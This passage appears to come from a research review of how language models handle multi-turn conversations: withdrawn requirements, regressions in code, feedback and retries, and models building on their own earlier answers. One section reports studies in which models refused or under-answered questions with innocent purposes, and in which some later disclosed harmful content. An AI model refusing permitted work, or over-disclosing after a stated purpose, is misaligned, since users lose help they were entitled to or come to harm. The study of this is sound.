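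A likely reason is that a complete request shows the model what kind of problem it has to solve. If the chef's bags, weights and prices are all there, the model can set up the right multiplication at once, and a correction only changes one of the numbers. If the price is missing, the model may invent one or solve a different problem. The mixed settings combine both difficulties, and all three models tested in them did worse than in either simpler setting. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute most failures to contextual inertia, but we can't tell from these scores alone whether the user's false values or the model's earlier answers caused the failures. The models are also small and no longer current.

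A larger and newer model showed the same pattern. Tack and colleagues put invented values in the early turns of each conversation and had the user revise them later, so that the last turn always arrived at the original problem. When the user revised two details and did nothing else, GPT 5.5's score went from 99% to 97% on math, from 80% to 77% on database queries and from 86% to 90% on software bugs. Switching to a different task twice lowered its scores much more, to 87.5% on math and 65% on database queries.

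These database results make it less likely that the collapse in Intent-Eval happens generally when models write queries in conversation. GPT 5.5 also lost only 4 points on the database problems when the user held back two details. The two studies use different problems and different kinds of user message. In the conversations by Tack and colleagues, the user states the new value when revising the request, whereas in Intent-Eval the user's deciding message refers back to a proposal that the model has to look up. A model is therefore probably more likely to follow "use 21% for the car" correctly than "yes, do that".

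Combining revisions, added details and task switches produced the larger losses. Tack and colleagues describe the relative drops as reaching roughly 30%, citing DeepSeek V3.2's fall from 76% to 53% on database queries. Some of their results are much worse, such as the same model's fall from 36% to 15% on a search task, a relative drop of 58%.

To test whether a model could identify what the user wanted, Tack and colleagues also asked GPT 5.1 to state the current request after each turn of the math conversations. It was right 96% of the time after two revised details but only 82% after two task switches. On database queries with two task switches, restating the correct request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored in a single turn.

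### Requirements that the user withdraws

Coding agents allow a cleaner test, because an agent can read the whole history of a request before it writes anything. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen agent set-ups on five tasks from real software projects. Each task came in five versions that ended with the same requirements. One version stated them once, another repeated them, and a third split them over several messages. In the fourth, the user asked for an old behaviour and then replaced it. In the fifth, the user asked for something temporary and then cancelled it.

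The agents succeeded 78.8% of the time with the direct version and 78.7% on average with the other four, which reached the final request by different routes. The agents had no code of their own from earlier turns that could interfere. This supports the idea that much of the trouble in ordinary conversations comes from work the model has already done, although the evidence comes from only five tasks.

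Wu and colleagues put more emphasis on another result. Of 100 cases in which an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of the other four in 35. In one of these, the user had replaced an old rule for handling a missing password or key, and the agent's program still followed the old rule. But chance could produce a similar figure, since an agent that failed 10% of the time at random would fail at least one of four further attempts in about 34% of cases.

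Smaller models have trouble with withdrawn requirements. In programming conversations of up to eight turns, *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) found that a model with about 8 billion weights went back to obeying requirements the user had withdrawn, and did so much more often when many requirements were in force. The relapses began as soon as the user withdrew the requirement, so they did not depend on a long conversation. *StateWise* (2026) cites a rise in relapses from 0.01 to 0.40 for a model of that size as the number of constraints grows. A running list of the requirements still in force removed the relapses, and a one-sentence note that a requirement had lapsed also helped.

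### New requests that break what already worked

In programming, a later request often adds to earlier ones without replacing them. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied whether the earlier behaviour still works after such additions. They turned 542 short Python tasks into eight-turn conversations. After the first version of the function, the user asked in turn for checks on invalid input, support for numbers written as text, caching, a new feature, reorganisation into a class, logging and a faster algorithm. After each turn, they reran the tests for the original task.

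In 40 to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the last program passed fewer of those tests than the first. GPT-4o's average pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4%, DeepSeek-V3's from 87.6% to 75.8% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 76.1% to 31.6%. For five of the six models, the largest loss came with the second or third request. All six are older models.

Four of the researchers classified 384 of the failures by hand. Forgetting or only partly recalling an earlier requirement caused 21.1% of them, while new code that conflicted with the old caused 55.7%. The most common conflict was a new check that rejected input the original task allowed. In these cases the model followed the latest request at the expense of the first, the reverse of early-prompt dominance.

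The results of two remedies fit that diagnosis. Restating all the earlier requirements at each turn raised Llama 3.1 8B's final pass rate from 31.6% to 35.8%. Testing the code after each turn, and retrying once from the last good version if the new code did worse, raised it to 47.3%, though this method had an advantage because it used the same tests that determined the score. DeepSeek-V3 improved by 4 points with restatement and 12 with testing, but its first answers, written before either remedy began, also happened to be more than 3 points better in those runs.

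The study did not test all eight requests in a single message, so it cannot show how much of the damage comes from spreading them over a conversation. A program with caching, logging and input checks is harder to write correctly even when everything is requested at once. A similar problem occurs in newer models and outside programming. In an example from *Seq@K* (2026), GPT-5.2 repeatedly revised a podcast review to meet 18 requirements. It went from failing four of them to failing one, but the ones it failed kept changing.

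### Clarifying a request that the model refused

Sometimes a user's first message gives the wrong impression, and later messages correct it. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) collected 398 questions that look harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media and then explains that the question is for a marketing course. For each question, the researchers listed the harmless facts such a user would need (18 on average) and measured how many a model supplied.

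The 14 models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% in their first reply. When the first message included the innocent purpose, they supplied between 25% and 72%. When the purpose emerged only in later messages, they supplied between 37% and 75% over the whole conversation. Thirteen of the 14 did better this way than when the first message included the purpose, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did about one point worse.

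The scoring partly explains why that looks like the opposite of getting lost. A fact counts if it appears anywhere in the conversation, so a model that writes several replies has more chances to include it than one that writes a single reply. Conversations in which the user never explained the purpose are a fairer comparison, since they also had several replies. In those, the models supplied only 15% to 50% of the facts, so the clarification itself made a real difference.

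Conversations that began with an outright refusal recovered more after clarification than those that began with a partial answer, partly because a refusal leaves more facts to supply. A refusal also leaves no mistaken answer for the model to build on, which would fit an explanation based on contextual inertia. Across all the conversations, though, models that supplied more facts in their first reply also tended to supply more in total.

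Models supplied 16.4 points more than their own average when replying to a follow-up message that explained the purpose, and 7.1 points less when the message merely objected to the refusal. Zheng and colleagues estimate that each clarifying message added about 10 points, regardless of how much the model had supplied at first.

Some models disclosed too much information after the user explained their request. The share of conversations containing a harmful reply rose from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B, which also supplied the most useful facts of any model.

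## When a first attempt fails and the model gets feedback or test results

Sometimes the user keeps the same request but objects to the answer, for example by explaining what is wrong with it or pasting in a failed test. The claim that most successes come on the first attempt is about these cases.

Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks on the first attempt and, after feedback, 12 of the remaining 30. Its conditional recovery, the share of initially failed tasks it later solves, is 40%. The first attempt accounts for 85% of its 82 successes, but that figure understates the importance of feedback because only 30 tasks were left to solve.

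If s is first-attempt success and r is conditional recovery, the share of successes that come on the first attempt is

s / (s + (1 − s)r)

This share depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. With s at 0.7, it is always at least 70%. On harder tasks, with s at 0.1, a recovery rate of 40% gives a share of 22%.

The recovery rate also includes tasks the model would have solved on a second attempt without feedback. If a fresh attempt would have solved 8 of the 30 tasks, the feedback accounts for only 4 of the 12 recoveries.

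The model may not have got worse when it solves only eight of the remaining 30 tasks after solving 70% at first, because the remaining tasks may be harder. For example, suppose 60 of the 100 tasks are easy and the model always solves them, while it solves each of the other 40 a quarter of the time. Its first attempt would solve the 60 easy tasks and about 10 hard ones. The remaining 30 would all be hard, so a second attempt would solve about seven or eight.

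The C++ test in *Let Execution Do the Teaching* shows how much the share of successes that come in the first round can vary. A model listed as Luna passed 25 of 104 runs in the first round of tests and 42 of the remaining 79 in the second, a recovery rate of 53.2%. Only 37% of its successes came in the first round. GLM-4.7-Flash passed 2 runs in the first round and 16 of the other 102 in the second.

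After training on C++ exercises, a version of GLM-4.7-Flash passed 47 runs in the first round and 17 of the remaining 57 in the second. The share of its successes that came in the first round rose from 11% to 73%, even though the share of first-round failures it fixed in the second round nearly doubled.

The test was small and had no condition with fresh attempts. The trained version's prompts also described the interface that the tests required, while the prompts for Luna and the untrained model did not. Some of their recoveries may have come from learning the interface from the first test report, in which case the feedback supplied a missing detail rather than correcting a mistake in reasoning.

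### Separating feedback from a second try

Self-repair became a popular idea in 2023. Self-Refine had models criticise and rewrite their own answers, and Reflexion had agents reflect on a failure before trying again. Both reported gains. Later studies questioned whether models can improve an answer without outside evidence, but researchers broadly agreed that they can when they have it.

*Seq@K*, released in October 2026, compares feedback with an equal number of fresh attempts. It uses two scores, each of which gives a model K attempts at each of N tasks:

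Pass@K = (1/N) Σᵢ E[max(Vᵢ(Y₁), …, Vᵢ(Y_K))], with Yₜ ~ π(· | xᵢ)

Seq@K = (1/N) Σᵢ E[max(Vᵢ(Y₁), …, Vᵢ(Y_K))], with Yₜ ~ π(· | xᵢ, Hₜ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the prompt for task i, and Vᵢ equals 1 if an answer passes and 0 if it fails. Taking the maximum means that a task counts as solved if any attempt passes. The model's probabilities over answers are written π, and E averages over the answers sampled from it. The scores differ only in Hₜ₋₁, which holds the earlier attempts and the feedback on each. Under Pass@K, every attempt starts from the prompt alone.

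Retrying from scratch can greatly raise the chance of solving a task, even without feedback. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent try has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (1 − 0.8⁵).

The researchers tested 16 models on seven benchmarks, usually with five attempts per task. Two involve Python programming, and the others include instructions with many conditions, health questions and research reports. In the coding tests, the task, the earlier attempts and the feedback all arrived in one user message. The model therefore read its old answers as quoted text rather than as its own turns in a chat, which may matter if models treat the two differently.

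The largest differences came on benchmarks that grade an answer against a list of requirements. In one, DKR, the model plays a specialist such as a strength coach or a podcast reviewer. None of the six models compared solved more than about 14% of the tasks in five fresh attempts. With feedback, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 7% to 50% and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14% to 43%.

Most of Claude Opus 4.7's successes on both DKR and AdvancedIF came after the first attempt. It solved no DKR task until it had received feedback. On AdvancedIF, a benchmark of instructions with many conditions, it solved 47% of tasks on the first attempt and all of them within five attempts.

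However, the critic that wrote the DKR feedback had read the grading requirements. For Claude Opus 4.7, that critic was the model itself. It could evidently criticise and improve its answer once it had the requirements, so its first attempt fell short because it didn't know the standard. A user who knows exactly what they want can supply the same information, but the result is weaker evidence about feedback from someone who can only tell that an answer is unsatisfactory.

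Gaining from extra fresh attempts and gaining from feedback also seem to be different abilities. Across 26 pairs of model and benchmark, the correlation between the two gains was −0.08, so there is no sign that a model that benefits from more attempts will also benefit from feedback. But with so few pairs, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.47 and +0.31, and in 11 of the pairs, extra attempts produced no gain.

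### How much the feedback tells the model

*Seq@K* used two kinds of feedback on code. One was just the message "Your previous solution failed the hidden tests. Please revise the code." The other listed up to two failed tests, each with its function call, expected output and actual output. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved within five attempts.

| Model | HumanEval Pro, fresh attempts | HumanEval Pro, verdict only | HumanEval Pro, failed tests shown | MBPP Pro, fresh attempts | MBPP Pro, verdict only | MBPP Pro, failed tests shown |
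|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 |

On HumanEval Pro, the four models scored within 11 points of one another with fresh attempts, but 52 points separated the best from the worst once they could see failed tests. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest score without feedback and the second highest with test details. When one of these models was chosen in a simulation using ten trial tasks, the choice based on five fresh attempts averaged 70.8% on other tasks with feedback, while the choice based on three attempts with feedback averaged 96.8%.

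A bare verdict improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's results by 26 and 17 points but did almost nothing for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash. The researchers think Claude Sonnet 4.6 could work out why its code had failed. A verdict may also help when a prompt allows two readings, because a model may choose the same wrong one in all five fresh attempts, while a verdict gives it a reason to try the other.

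The scores for fresh attempts look low for short Python exercises, which suggests that some prompts omit details the tests require. The researchers removed 15 of the original 100 tasks because the tests called a function that the prompt never named, and they say other defects may remain. The failed tests shown to the model also counted toward its score. Scores of 97% and 98% therefore show that a strong model can adapt its code to a visible failure, but they probably overstate how often it could repair a program with incomplete tests.

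On DKR, a critique helped much more than a bare verdict or a fresh attempt only when the critic had seen the grading requirements. Across five models, the best later answer satisfied an average of 36.5% of the requirements that the first answer had failed when the model made fresh attempts, 34.4% when it received a bare verdict, and 36.8% when it received a critique from a model that had not seen the requirements. With a critique from a model that had seen them, the average was 73.8%.

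*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* varied the amount of information more gradually. The researchers took good answers from OpenAI's o3 and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each. For instance, an instruction to delete inactive users from a database lost the "inactive" condition, so it would have deleted all users. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then had to improve the answers. The table gives the percentage of planted errors they fixed.

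| What the model learns | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it should improve the answer | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| That there is a problem | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the problem is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Full feedback resolved about 68% of the cases Gemini 3 Flash missed without help and about 62% of those Qwen3-8B missed, so by that measure the two models used it about equally well. When told only that a problem existed, they resolved about 25% and 20%, respectively. The researchers conclude that Qwen3-8B benefits more from feedback. It did gain more percentage points, but Gemini 3 Flash fixed most errors unaided and had little left to gain. These comparisons are approximate because the two intermediate conditions used a smaller sample of the questions.

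o3 wrote the underlying answers, and neither model had made the errors while trying to solve the problem, so the experiment doesn't test whether models defend their own answers. Another model judged whether each error was fixed. Its judgments agreed well with human ones on the planted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) but only slightly better than chance on complaints from real conversations (0.24). The study's figures for real conversations, such as the rise from 70% to 89%, are therefore much less reliable.

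Experiments that rely on automated grading can also miss the benefit of feedback. When the researchers asked a strong model which of two revisions was better, it often preferred the one written without feedback. In cases from real conversations where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

*3DCodeEdit* (2026) tests the newest models in this area on editing programs that build objects in the 3D software Blender. A user might ask for a taller backrest on an armchair, and the model has to change the code without seeing the chair. A grader then checks images of the result against a list of requirements.

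In one part of the study, the model could revise its work on 312 of the tasks for up to eight rounds. It either checked its own work or received feedback from a reviewer, another model that looked at the images. The reviewer wrote its own checklist from the user's request, which avoids showing the model part of the grading. The table gives the percentage of edits that met every requirement. The last column divides the gain from full feedback by the share of edits that failed at first. This equals the conditional recovery, the share of those failed edits that were later fixed, if revision spoiled no successful edit.

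| Model | First attempt | Rereads its own code | Sees images of its result | Learns which items failed | Learns how they failed | Recovery with full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 64.7 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 75.6 | 85.6 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.6 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.6 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 67.3 | 71.2 | 42% |
| GPT-6-luna | 36.9 | 42.6 | 49.7 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 46% |
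| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.0 | 31.4 | 33.0 | 43.6 | 50.3 | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4 | 15.4 | – | 17.9 | 22.8 | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 11.9 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 16.7 | 5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 8.7 | 10.6 | – | 13.1 | 13.5 | 5% |

About three quarters of GPT-6.1-sol's successes came on the first attempt, but it also corrected 59% of its failures when given full feedback. The weakest models corrected very few of their failures, even though these included many edits that were easy for stronger models. Using a correction evidently takes some of the same skill as getting the task right on the first attempt.

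GPT-6.1-sol scored 75.6% when the feedback listed the items that had failed and 85.6% when it described what was wrong. This was the largest gain from a description, compared with an average of 4.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 gained only 1.3 points, so knowing which requirement had failed was nearly enough for that model. Even the list of failed items contains much more information than the bare verdicts in the coding tests.

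Models rarely revised their work after looking at images of it. The strong models made 0.6 revisions or fewer on average, compared with at least 2.7 when a reviewer commented. Much of the benefit of feedback here may come from telling the model that it has not finished.

GPT-6-luna is a weaker editor than the three models at the top of the table, but its feedback helped them about as much as their own feedback from a separate conversation. Feedback also helped more than extra thinking, since GPT-6.1-sol reached only 74.7% in a single attempt at its best reasoning setting. But the study did not try several fresh attempts, so the recovery rates include some luck.

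### Asking for something better

A user who can't say what is wrong may just ask for an improvement. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had models revise their answers in 12-turn conversations, using 50 problems each in coding, math and the generation of scientific ideas. Some requests were vague, such as "Improve it". Others were specific, such as a request for faster code or a more detailed explanation of each step.

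Code was most often correct at the start. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 90% of the tests on its first turn in one condition, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Specific requests improved the quality they named, such as readability, even as the code stopped working. In math, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy rose from 6.9% to 40.5% over the 12 turns. Its accuracy reached about 82% when the user kept asking for more detail, but only 44% or less when the requests were vague.

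The experiment's design accounts for much of this apparent evidence that success in coding comes early. At each turn, the model saw only its previous answer and the new request, not the original problem, so it could not check whether a change still met the requirements. Errors could therefore build up from turn to turn. The model also received these requests whether or not its answer was already right, so one that had solved the problem on the first try could only make its answer worse.

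The math result is hard to believe. The problems were among the hardest in the benchmark, and a small model is unlikely to solve four fifths of them just because someone asks for more detail. A Gemini model graded the answers, and it may have marked wrong answers correct because their explanations were longer. All four models that Javaji and colleagues tested are now old. The study is best read as a warning about repeatedly polishing an answer without going back to the original request.

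### What goes wrong in a revision

*Seq@K* also reports what the models changed after a failed attempt. On the two coding benchmarks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the attempt that had just failed, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

In one task with a faulty prompt, the tests called a function named `any_account_below_zero`, but the prompt gave it a different name. The feedback showed the call, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash submitted the same code three times. In its fourth attempt it remarked on the mismatch, but called it a copy-paste error in the prompt and kept the old name.

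Other revisions change the wrong thing. In one task, the model was an adviser on side jobs, told to decline unrelated questions, and a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered the question and was told in feedback that it should have declined. In each revision it kept arguing the point and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits and then commissions. It failed all five attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

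To see how common this is, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 842 revisions from four of the benchmarks. It classified 22% as satisfying none of the feedback, 34% as satisfying some and 44% as satisfying all. A second model assigned the same category to 80% of a sample. No human checked the labels, so they are good enough to show that the problem is common but not to rank the models.

A revision can follow all the feedback and still fail because it breaks a requirement that the previous version met. This happened more often on the benchmarks with many requirements than in coding. Later requests damage working programs in a similar way. The risk of breaking what already works is a reason to restate what must stay the same when asking for a correction.

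Revisions usually do limited damage to what was already right, though. In the DKR comparison, the best later answers broke only about 2% of the requirements that the first answers had met and, with well-informed feedback, repaired 74% of those that the first answers had failed. These figures favour the models somewhat because they leave out the revisions that turned out worse.

When the researchers replaced the earlier attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on the health questions, 7.2 on the research reports and 6.1 on DKR. It hardly changed in coding or on AdvancedIF. The old attempts were evidently useful on some tasks, perhaps because feedback such as "the third paragraph is too certain" is hard to act on without seeing the paragraph. The summaries may also have carried over the same mistakes, so this result does not show that a model's own errors are harmless.

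### When the feedback nearly gives the answer away

Incomplete feedback cannot explain all the failures. *Feedback Friction* tested models in 2025 with feedback that was close to ideal. A solver model attempted a problem, and if it failed, a second model wrote feedback on the mistake. The second model had the correct answer and, where available, a full worked solution, but it masked the final answer in its feedback. The solver then tried again, up to ten times.

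The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, two Llama 4 models and Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included competition math, trivia, science questions and five-digit multiplication.

Scores rose quickly in the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Each model's ceiling was the score it would have reached if it had fully used the feedback. After ten corrections, even the best models were still 15 to 25% below their ceilings on AIME 2024, a math competition, and 3 to 8% below them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

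The feedback helped. Llama 4 Maverick finished at 73.3% on AIME 2024, 26.7 points (eight of the 30 problems) higher than when it was told only whether its answers were correct. Both versions of Claude 3.7 became almost perfect at multiplying ordinary numbers. No model got beyond 20% when the numbers were in hexadecimal (base 16). This was partly because the feedback was poorer there, but a hint may also be of little use to a model that can't carry out the procedure.

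The GPQA results are the most informative because each question has only four options. A model that knew nothing could find the right one after at most three wrong answers by never repeating a rejected option. Llama 4 Maverick had ten retries, but it finished at about 86% when told only whether each answer was right or wrong. It must have repeated rejected options on the remaining questions, so lack of knowledge cannot explain these failures. Detailed feedback raised its score to 96.5%.

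To find out why the models stopped improving, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved by cause of failure. Depending on the task, o4-mini attributed between 63% and 100% of them to Claude failing to use the feedback. On trivia and general knowledge, o4-mini attributed between 25% and 31% of the failures to bad feedback. The model giving the feedback had the correct answer but did not always explain the mistake properly.

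The researchers found no link between resistance and how familiar a topic was, measured by traffic to its Wikipedia page. Resistance was not noticeably worse on problems that needed more reasoning steps, and different models resisted on different questions. The version of the paper published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, reported that models resisted correction most when they were confident, although an early version had ruled out overconfidence as a cause.

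They measured confidence by taking 50 answers to the same prompt and grouping them by their final result. If P(Cᵢ) is the estimated probability of group i, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

Fifty identical results give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two results gives about 0.69, so low entropy means high confidence. When entropy was lowest, the models recovered from almost none of their failures, compared with 40% to 80% at higher entropy.

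The link between confidence and resistance to correction is real, but it comes partly from how confidence was measured. The model gave the 50 answers after reading the feedback, so if it gave the same wrong answer every time, it had already resisted the correction. Measuring confidence before the feedback would give better evidence that confidence causes the resistance. Still, if several tries after a correction produce the same mistake, more of the same feedback is unlikely to help.

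The researchers also asked the models whether they understood the feedback and would update their view. The models said yes to each question more than 95% of the time, then often repeated their mistakes. These replies may be little more than politeness learned in training, so whether the answer changes is a better sign that a model has used the feedback.

Raising the temperature with each round made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already proved wrong helped more, though scores still fell short of the ceiling. This method would help when a model repeats wrong answers, but not when it cannot find the right one.

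### Which feedback models use well

Results on newer models suggest that models, at least the strongest ones, now leave a failed answer unchanged less often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never resubmitted failed code, and all seven models that *Seq@K* tested on AdvancedIF solved at least 93% of the tasks within five attempts when they could see which requirements they had missed. No study has repeated the 2025 experiment on current models, so easier tasks could also explain the improvement.

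Models use feedback best when it contains something they could not easily have worked out, such as an unstated requirement, the output a test expected or how an object looks from the side. Strong models can often fix an error when told only which requirement they failed, while weaker ones need to be told how to fix it.

Telling a model only that its answer is wrong helps mainly when the model is strong and the task, such as coding, lets it reason about the cause. On other tasks, this feedback may work no better than asking for a fresh attempt. A critique from someone who doesn't know what counts as success can be just as unhelpful. Vague requests for improvement are riskier because, like an unsupported "are you sure?", they don't establish that there is an error.

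## First explanation: models build on their own earlier answers

When a request arrives in pieces, a model often answers before it has all of them and fills the gaps with guesses. The guesses stay in the transcript alongside the user's facts, and the model reads both before each new reply. According to the first explanation, models get lost because they then treat their own guesses as part of the user's request.

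The snowball problem shows how this could happen. The user asks how long until Jay is ready, then mentions that the snowball fight is with his sister. Suppose the model assumes she is helping him make snowballs. When the user says that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, the model writes that the two of them make 40. The user adds that he wants 60, and the model answers an hour and a half. Finally, the user says that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The model subtracts the 8 that melt each hour from 40, divides 60 by 32 and answers just under two hours.

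The right answer is five hours. Although the model used every fact it received and made no arithmetic mistakes, it wrongly assumed that the sister was helping. The user never said she was, but no later message contradicts the assumption, so nothing prompts the model to drop it.

If this explanation is right, models should do better when they wait to answer, and deleting their earlier replies should restore much of the accuracy they lose in conversation.

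### Early answers and long answers

Laban and colleagues grouped their sharded conversations by how soon the model first attempted an answer. They could do this only for the Python function and math tasks, because in the other four tasks the models usually answered on the first turn. When the first answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, the average score was 30.9. It rose to 40.5, 51.7 and 60.4 in the next three groups, and to 64.4 when the first answer came in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher in the last group than in the first, though some did not improve steadily. DeepSeek-R1's score, for example, fell from 66.4 in the fourth group to 50.2 in the last.

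The scoring makes this difference more striking. One correct attempt at any point was enough, so an early answer could lower the score only by making later attempts worse.

Still, this is a correlation, because the researchers did not control when the models answered. Some problems may be both harder to solve and more likely to get an early answer. Most of the models also scored lower in programming than in math, so if they tended to answer sooner in programming, the mix of tasks would produce part of the pattern.

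How the timing of the first answer is measured may matter too, because a conversation ends as soon as the model gets the right answer. Suppose a model first answers on turn one of a six-part problem. If it gets the problem right on turn three, its first answer came a third of the way through the conversation. If it never does, the conversation runs for six turns and the first answer came a sixth of the way through. Measuring against the number of turns that took place would therefore move successful conversations into the later groups, while measuring against the number of parts in the problem would not. The paper's description fits either method.

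Comparing runs of the same model on the same problem is more convincing. Laban and colleagues did this for reply length, ranking each model's ten conversations on a problem from shortest to longest replies. The fifth of conversations with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and the fifth with the longest scored 35.6. Shorter replies went with better scores in five of the six tasks. The exception was calling software services, where the conversations with the longest replies scored 50.8 and those with the shortest scored 41.5. The overall difference is much smaller than the one for timing, and it is uncertain whether longer replies cause lower scores, since a confused model may write more.

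Answers also got longer during a conversation. In programming, database queries and summaries, the first attempt was about as long as a single-turn answer, which the model gave after seeing the full request at the start, but each further attempt was longer on average. By the end, answers were 20 to 300% longer than single-turn ones. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters in conversation, compared with 668 in a single turn, and correct database queries averaged 129, compared with 113.

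A program has to meet the same requirements whether they arrive in one message or over several, so extra requirements can't explain the extra length. Laban and colleagues think the models patch their old answers without removing the assumptions behind them. They also suspect that reasoning models did no better than the others because their replies were 33% longer, which left more room for assumptions.

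However, a model can wait for the missing detail and still answer badly. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) trained models on conversations about financial data in which some questions were ambiguous. The models quickly learned when to ask and when to answer, but their final answers remained much less accurate than those choices, even when they had chosen correctly. A model that asks first has made no guess to build on, so premature answers cannot account for all the errors.

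### How closely a new answer follows the last one

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who published their study of contextual inertia in July 2026 in the *Findings* of ACL, a computational-linguistics conference, tried to measure the tendency directly. They had GPT-4o compare a model's final answer with the reply just before it. GPT-4o rated the similarity of their structure and reasoning as weak (1), moderate (2) or strong (3). The researchers then separated the conversations that ended in a right answer from those that ended in a wrong one. If I is the rating and H is the history of the conversation, their finding is

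P(I | H led to a right answer) ≈ P(I | H led to a wrong answer)

In both groups, most final answers were strongly similar to the reply before.

A good new answer will sometimes repeat most of the old one, for example when the user adds only that the snowballs melt. It is more worrying that the models stayed as close to replies that misled them as to replies that helped them. But a three-point scale can miss important differences when most ratings are at the top, and an answer that corrects the one number that matters could still get a 3.

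GPT-4o also sorted the failed conversations into three categories by cause. In the first, an earlier reply was wrong and the model carried the error forward. In the second, the earlier replies looked correct but made the user's next message misleading. In the third, the earlier replies were generally sound and the model went wrong only at the end, for instance by losing track of the question. GPT-4o traced 70 to 90% of the failures to earlier replies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues included only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when given all the information at once, so lack of ability probably explains few of these failures.

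The figure is based on where GPT-4o found a mistake, and that mistake may not have caused the failure. In a sharded conversation, most early answers are wrong because the model doesn't yet have all the facts. A classifier looking for an earlier mistake will therefore usually find one, even when the model would have failed without it.

### Taking the model's replies away

A better test is to keep all the user's messages, remove the model's replies and check whether accuracy recovers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) compared five versions of the transcript.

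| Version | User's earlier messages | Model's earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | All | All |
| Replies omitted | All | A placeholder for each |
| Replies summarised | All | One sentence for each |
| Last exchange only | The latest one | The latest one |
| Everything deleted | None | None |

They tested GPT-5.2 and three open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. On 103 sharded math problems from the set by Laban and colleagues, they compared the full transcript with a version without the models' earlier replies. Accuracy with the full transcript was about as low as in the 2025 experiment, and omitting the replies partly restored it.

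Some of the recovered cases closely match the first explanation. In one, the model invented a detail early on and carried it through several turns to a wrong answer. In another, the model kept relying on the same faulty reasoning from turn to turn until it said the problem was impossible.

The test may understate the recovery because the placeholders came with an instruction to focus only on the user's most recent message. That instruction is poorly suited to a sharded problem, where the question comes at the start and the latest message may contain only a detail, such as the fact that snowballs melt.

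Huang and colleagues also used 350 real conversations of five to ten turns from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. GPT-5 compared replies written with the full transcript to replies written with a reduced version, and chose the better one in each pair. One of the researchers checked 80 of these quality judgments and agreed with 74.

Replacing the full transcript with a summary and keeping only the last exchange each gave replies of comparable quality for three of the four models, where "comparable" allowed for small losses. Omitting all of the model's earlier replies met this standard for only one model, and deleting the entire earlier conversation met it for none.

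The replies in those transcripts came from whichever chatbot the user had originally talked to. When the transcripts instead contained each model's own earlier replies, two of the open models gave better answers with those replies removed. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave better answers overall with the full transcript.

So much of a transcript is dispensable partly because people change the subject. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of users' later messages as new requests that made sense on their own.

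### What models carry over

In one of the real conversations, a user asked for code to plot some data with UMAP, a method that draws complex data as a flat map with similar items close together. Later the user wrote "Use TSNE instead", meaning t-SNE, a similar method. When its old code was still in the conversation, GPT-5.2 adapted that code and kept the setting `metric="jaccard"`, which determines how the program measures similarity. Without the old code, it wrote a new t-SNE function with standard settings.

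Huang and colleagues call the leftover setting a bug because, they say, it is incompatible with the t-SNE method in the scikit-learn library. But scikit-learn's t-SNE accepts the setting, which is a reasonable choice for the yes-or-no data in this conversation. The example is therefore good evidence that the model copied from its earlier answer, but weaker evidence that the copying did harm.

The harm is clearer in a conversation about novels with child narrators. Qwen3-4B included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among them, though both have adult narrators. The user then pasted in an essay that mentioned neither book and asked for an abstract. The model put both books in the abstract, but it did not do so when its earlier replies were missing from the conversation.

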